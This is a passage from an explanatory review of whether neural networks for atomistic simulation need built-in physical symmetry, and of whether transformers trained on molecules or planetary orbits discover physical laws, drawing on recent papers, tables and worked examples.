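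After longer training, the largest of these transformers, with 302 million parameters, reached an error of 14.7. A medium-sized eSEN reached 6.8 on the same data. The transformer processed about 25,000 atoms a second, compared with 15,000 for a small eSEN whose error was 13.0 or less. So neither penalty produced a network as accurate as the best symmetric architecture, but the second produced one that was faster than a small symmetric network and close to it in accuracy.

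### Larger unconstrained networks

Other unconstrained networks have done much better. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that such networks can be as accurate as the best equivariant ones on large and varied datasets.

The most direct support for the bitter lesson comes from Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*. Their network, AllScAIP, has to learn rotation from data, but they could give it extra information about angles and distances. They tested whether this helped with two sizes of network and two sizes of dataset:

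| Training examples | Parameters | Force error with the extra information | Force error without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 35 million | 9.35 | 10.21 | 9% |
| 4 million | 85 million | 6.88 | 7.55 | 10% |
| 102 million | 35 million | 6.61 | 7.22 | 9% |
| 102 million | 85 million | 5.10 | 5.23 | 3% |

The benefit shrank only when the network and the dataset were both large. Then the network without the extra information predicted energies slightly better and ran 3.6 times as fast. However, four combinations are too few to establish an exponent. The networks also processed about three times as many examples in total when training on the larger dataset. The extra information is a much weaker form of knowledge than an equivariant architecture.

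Letting all atoms exchange information, instead of only neighbours, was one part of the design that reduced the error substantially at every scale. This also fits the bitter lesson, since it removes an assumption about which atoms affect each other.

Unconstrained networks can also need less memory. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tested one such network, PET, on properties other than forces, including electron density and how molecules respond to electric fields. A single graphics processor could hold 14 times as many atoms with PET as with NequIP-L and twice as many as with MACE-MDP, both of which are equivariant networks. Equivariant layers need far more computing resources as they represent finer directional detail, while the resources PET needs don't depend on that detail.

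Limiting the detail saves memory but can make some answers impossible to learn. In a test on gold crystals, equivariant networks limited in this way often predicted the finest components for new structures no better than always answering zero would. PET learned these components from a single example structure, though its smallest version needed a change to its final layers to do so.

These results don't show that PET scales better. Abbott and colleagues ran MACE-MDP without software that speeds up such networks. PET clearly beat NequIP-L on electron density only after they gave PET a better-defined target, and nobody has trained NequIP-L on that target. PET's errors in respecting symmetry also remained large for the finest parts of the density. But when they averaged PET's worst predictions of molecular spectra over 24 orientations, only one improved appreciably. As with the plain network,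 most of the error didn't come from failing to respect symmetry. Here, the cause was probably a lack of similar molecules in the training data.

### Why the results differ

Much depends on which network represents the unconstrained approach. Several networks have trained on the same four million examples, going through them 80 times. Their force errors are comparable if the researchers used the same validation molecules, as the matching categories in their results suggest:

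| Network | Is rotation built in? | Force error |
|---|---|---|
| eSEN, medium | Yes | 6.8 |
| AllScAIP, 85 million parameters | No, but it receives information about angles and distances | 6.9 |
| AllScAIP without that information | No | 7.6 |
| GemNet-OC | Yes | 9.0 |
| Transformer of Elhag and colleagues, 302 million parameters | No, but it trains with a penalty | 14.7 |

The best unconstrained network performs almost as well as the best equivariant one, while the worst has twice the error. Testing only the worst would make symmetry look essential. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain network had only five layers because it got worse with more. Their ordinary transformer hardly learned anything, but the results of Elhag and colleagues show that transformers can learn this task.

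All of these networks have some built-in knowledge, so the dispute is about which knowledge to build in. The plain network uses relative positions, so moving a whole molecule doesn't change its predictions, and it is built on the assumption that nearby atoms matter most. AllScAIP calculates the energy as a sum over atoms, and one version calculates forces from the energy so that energy is conserved.

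The steep curve for eSEN comes entirely from small networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained plain networks with up to 79 million parameters, but the memory limit of one GPU kept their largest eSEN to 3.7 million. AllScAIP lost most of its benefit from the extra information only at 85 million parameters, so a curve that is steep for small networks may flatten for larger ones.

Differences in training probably explain less. Data augmentation makes little difference in a single pass through the data. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained for 100 passes on 1% of their data, augmentation prevented overfitting but did not raise the exponent, and the gap with eSEN kept growing. They did not test pretraining networks to undo random displacements of atoms, which has helped at least one unconstrained network, Orb. Such pretraining might lower the curve or make it steeper.

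Measuring training in hours instead of operations did not change their result, but training is only part of the computation. Simulating one nanosecond in steps of a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, means running the network a million times. A chemist may therefore prefer a network that is 3.6 times as fast, even if its force error is 3% higher.

Brehmer and colleagues isolated the effect of symmetry better than Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who compared architectures that differ in much more than symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers that were otherwise similar and found no change in the exponent. The evidence so far suggests that representing geometry in detail makes the curve steeper for small networks, and that large unconstrained networks can learn much of this detail themselves. But nobody has measured both kinds of network over the same wide range.

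### When feedback is expensive

The bitter lesson depends on more data becoming available. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue that this condition fails when each answer takes a long time to check. A million checks take about 12 days at one second each, but 114 years at one hour each. Many of AI's best-known successes had feedback in under a second. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned from about 4.9 million games of Go against itself, whereas a single chemical synthesis can take weeks.

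If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success, but 50 attempts give only a 4.9% chance. If an expert's advice raises the chance per attempt to 5%, 50 attempts give a 92% chance. Checking many attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total cost.

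Rozanov and colleagues tested the idea on language models that write code for GPUs, where checking the code takes minutes. They told the models to work as a human programmer would, first getting the code to compile, then to run, and then to give correct results. With these instructions, gpt-oss-120b solved 33% of tasks correctly, up from 21%. Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 2% to 12%, but a version with more training on code improved only from 22% to 23%.

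In this last comparison, expertise helped the model that knew little about code, but additional training data helped more. The experiment did not vary how long feedback took, and the expertise was in the prompt, not the architecture. It therefore shows that advice can help when attempts are limited, but not that slow feedback makes built-in knowledge necessary.

When feedback is hard to obtain, a model may also be able to learn first from data that are easier to produce. Abbott and colleagues trained PET on the results of a quantum-mechanical method that takes fairly little compute, then adapted it to one that takes much more. Ten training examples, plus 80 for validation, were enough for the adapted model to beat a widely used, less compute-intensive method on the error measure used in training. This works only if the easily produced data resemble the data that are hard to obtain, which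 is less likely for a new drug's effect on patients than for electron density.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train pairs of networks that differ only in whether they enforce rotational symmetry, using both the best attention-based design and a plain one. Researchers would train both networks in each pair at sizes from about a million to several hundred million parameters, with equal effort on tuning, pretraining, augmentation and efficient code. They would compare the networks using the same number of hours on the same hardware. They would also fit scaling curves to the smaller networks' results and publish predictions for the largest before training them.

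Measuring force errors alone wouldn't be enough, because tiny average errors in energy and force can coexist with badly wrong simulations, as Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*. Suppose certain arrangements of atoms have a true probability of one in a million, but a network underestimates their energy by 20 times the thermal energy. This multiplies their odds relative to other arrangements by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so a long enough simulation will spend 99.8% of its time in them. A test set of 10,000 typical arrangements has only a 1% chance of including one. This is a worst case, but symmetry alone doesn't rule it out, so the experiment should also check whether long simulations reproduce known properties such as density.

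The competing accounts predict different results. Suppose that the unconstrained network has twice the error of the equivariant one at some compute budget, and both then get 100 times as much compute. If symmetry only reduces error by a constant factor, the ratio of their errors will still be about 2. With the exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found for eSEN and the plain network, the ratio will be almost 7. If the bitter lesson applies, it will fall towards 1 and, with enough compute, below it.

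## Can a network discover the knowledge unaided?

Large networks without built-in symmetry can predict the forces in molecules almost as well as networks that have it, so they may have learned some of the physics from data. But low error doesn't show that a network has learned a law. Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits as ellipses before Newton explained their shape by gravity. A network that predicts orbits might have learned their shape, the law of gravity or neither, and finding out which requires interpreting the network.

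### Attention between atoms

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. It received the atoms' types and coordinates and the molecule's charge and spin, but no list of neighbouring atoms. Training used randomly rotated copies of the molecules, which gave the transformer some help with rotational symmetry. The paper's earlier title, *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, is therefore more accurate.

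In a transformer, each atom receives information from the others, weighted by attention weights that add up to 1. After training, the average attention between two atoms fell with their distance r, roughly as 1/r² in the early layers and 1/r in the later ones. The electric force between two charges falls as 1/r² and their energy as 1/r, so Kreiman and colleagues interpret attention as the interaction strength the network has learned.

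They tested this on real molecular shapes with invented energies:

E = Σ 1/rᵢⱼ^α

The sum runs over all pairs of atoms, and α was 1, 2 or 4. The exponents read from the attention of small networks trained on little data correlated with the true ones (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), but their values were far off. With only three exponents, a high R² is weak evidence. Exponents of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 would give an R² of 0.997, although all three are much too small. The exponents moved towards the true values as the data and networks grew, which is better evidence, though they stayed slightly too low.

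Even an exact match wouldn't show that attention measures interaction strength. Each atom receives a list of numbers, called the value, from another atom, multiplied by the attention weight. A weight of 0.01 on a value of size 100 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on a value of size 2. The weights also add up to a fixed total, so if a second neighbour arrives at the same distance as the first, the attention to the first may halve, although the electric force between the original pair stays the same. The averages also hide large differences between attention heads, which each have their own weights. One head attended almost entirely to the nearest atom, and another attended more to distant atoms than to close ones.

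Kreiman and colleagues also show how attention could produce a power law. Each head's weights fall as e^(−σr²), and the network combines heads with different values of σ, using the fact that

1/r² = ∫₀^∞ e^(−r²t) dt

In this construction, the power law appears only when the network adds up the heads' outputs. No single head's attention follows it, so the law might not show up in a plot of attention even if the network uses it.

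A randomised network would show how much of the pattern arises without learning. A more direct test would block the attention between two atoms and measure the change in the predicted energy. If α is 2 and attention carries the interaction, the change should fall to about a quarter when the distance doubles. Researchers could also set the exponent themselves. Shen's *Power law attention biases for molecular transformers* adds p · log r to each attention score, which multiplies the weight by r^p before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If researchers fixed the attention entirely at r^p and the network predicted the invented energies equally well for every p, the exponent would be little evidence about the law.

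Kreiman and colleagues have better evidence from the network's outputs. When they varied the distance between two water molecules, the predicted energy closely followed the curve from quantum-mechanical calculations. So the network had learned how this interaction depends on distance, regardless of what its attention measures.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Planetary orbits are a simpler test because the law is short and well known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming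 that the planets hadn't moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its present state, meaning the masses and the relative position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues designed an "inductive bias probe" to test whether the network relies on this state when it learns something new:

1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different linear function of the state.
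2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Give every copy the same new orbits and compare the answers.

If two orbits bring a planet to nearly the same state, each copy should give nearly the same answer for both. But the copies often gave different answers for similar states, and they also often gave similar answers for states that were very different.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The program found five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance r. When a simple model received the true state instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², all five times.

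This comparison favours the simple model, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and the transformer saw only positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from their motions. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

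The network may have kept only the information its training required. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, these networks produced incorrect boards that often allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones.

### What fine-tuning can destroy

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training conditions:

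| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning made speed and distance harder to read from the deeper layers. Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, since the star had the same mass in every fine-tuning example. Narrow data could explain the poor results when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their network on the real solar system. But they report that the five strange formulas came from systems whose stars had between half and five times the sun's mass.

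The probe's success also has limits. Symbolic regression on its readings gave 1/r² plus a leftover term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. The comparison with raw positions is weak, because force isn't a linear function of position. A randomised network would be a stricter control, because it too transforms positions nonlinearly.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that were poor at predicting simulated explosions of stars. Linear probes for the gas's energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71, presumably because the network learned the answer from the new examples.

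Both groups may be right about the orbits, because the force may be readable from the original network and still not help it learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because people use such models by adapting them, and knowledge that disappears during adaptation is of little use for that.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the network instead of the test. They first found a problem with how Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and every bin began training with its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly (the best linear estimate of a coordinate had an R² of 0.86), which makes it hard to compute a force that depends on distance.

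Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct small errors before they built up. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could see:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's shape and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

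With two positions, the network seems to work like Newton, and with 100, like Kepler. Two are enough for Newton's method because, for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · current − previous + Δt² · acceleration

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, and the star's gravity gives it an acceleration of 1. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 earlier it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.2² · 1 = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

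Rearranging the same formula gives the acceleration from three successive positions using only addition and subtraction, apart from a constant factor. A linear probe might therefore find the direction and size of the pull in each coordinate even if the network worked out the next position some other way. The probe also recovered the total strength of the force, which is stronger evidence that the network computes the force because it takes more than addition and subtraction. Researchers could test whether the network uses the force with an interchange intervention, which would replace the network's representation of the force with one from another orbit. If the network uses it, the predicted position should shift by Δt² times the change in acceleration.

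The test was also easier than the original one, because every star had the same mass. If the star in the example were twice as heavy, the same two positions would lead to a pull of 0.08 instead of 0.04. A network needs at least three positions to work out the star's mass, so one limited to two could not predict the varied systems that Vafa and colleagues used.

The networks that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipses. The network found the force only after people had, in effect, built in the assumption that forces depend on the present and not on the distant past. This assumption is domain knowledge, although it is much less specific than the law itself. *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (Liu, 2026) considers a strict limit on past information undesirable for tasks such as video generation, and suggests making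 only some attention heads local.

An ellipse correctly describes an undisturbed orbit, but the two methods give different predictions if something suddenly pushes the planet. A network that computes the force can continue from the first two positions after the push, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions will still use positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to handle unfamiliar situations better, but call this speculation.

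### What counts as having learned a law

A further standard comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They study networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. To be faithful, such a network must represent different states of the environment differently, and its internal state must change as the environment does:

f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

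Here zₜ is the internal state the network computes from its observations up to time t, aₜ is the action, and f̂ is the network's prediction of its next internal state. This is a form of equivariance in which the transformation is one step of time.

A probe can't test this second condition. Suppose a trolley moves one metre per step, and a network records its position correctly but predicts moves of two metres. A probe will read the right position from every observation, yet after ten steps the network's prediction will be ten metres off. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three leading kinds of model on simple control tasks and found that none succeeded by modelling the environment faithfully. Some that learned from images earned high rewards even though their internal predictions soon went wrong.

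Each test of whether a network has learned a law can therefore mislead in both directions:

| Test | How a network without the law could pass | How a network with the law could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | It fits curves to past positions | Small errors build up over many steps |
| A probe finds the force | The probe does the calculation, or the network never uses the result | The network stores the force nonlinearly |
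| Correct forces after fine-tuning | The new examples teach it the law | Fine-tuning erases the law |
| A correct statement of the law | The law was in its training text | It has no way to express what it computes |

The benchmark *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) reduces the problem in the last row by asking language models to find the laws of invented worlds. In one example, a model correctly found a force that falls as 1/r, but it attributed the force to every particle instead of only one and missed a constant drift to the north. Its explanation scored 0.40 out of 1, so learning a law can be a matter of degree. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly treats Kepler's ellipses as a greater understanding than curves fitted separately to each planet's path across the sky.

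Most of these tests require someone to know the law already, which is a drawback for scientific discovery, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge of their probes. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that frequencies inside a network trained on simulated orbits varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to Kepler's −1.5, but the researchers knew which relation to check. Symbolic regression can propose an unfamiliar formula, but someone still has to choose the quantities that may appear in it, as Vafa and colleagues did with the two masses and the distance.

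Building part of the physics into a network makes the rest of what it learns easier to interpret. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts the orbit transformer with a network that represents bodies and the forces between pairs of them, from which researchers could recover the law of gravity. It also warns that assumptions imposed too rigidly can hide the effect a scientist hopes to find. For instance, a network restricted to forces between pairs could not represent a force that exists only when three bodies are present. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) instead builds in the general form of mechanics and lets the network learn the interaction. The network's force error was 2.1% on new simulated trajectories, and the researchers then used symbolic regression to search for a formula for the interaction. However, they chose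 the training examples using prior knowledge that this force acts mainly at short distances.
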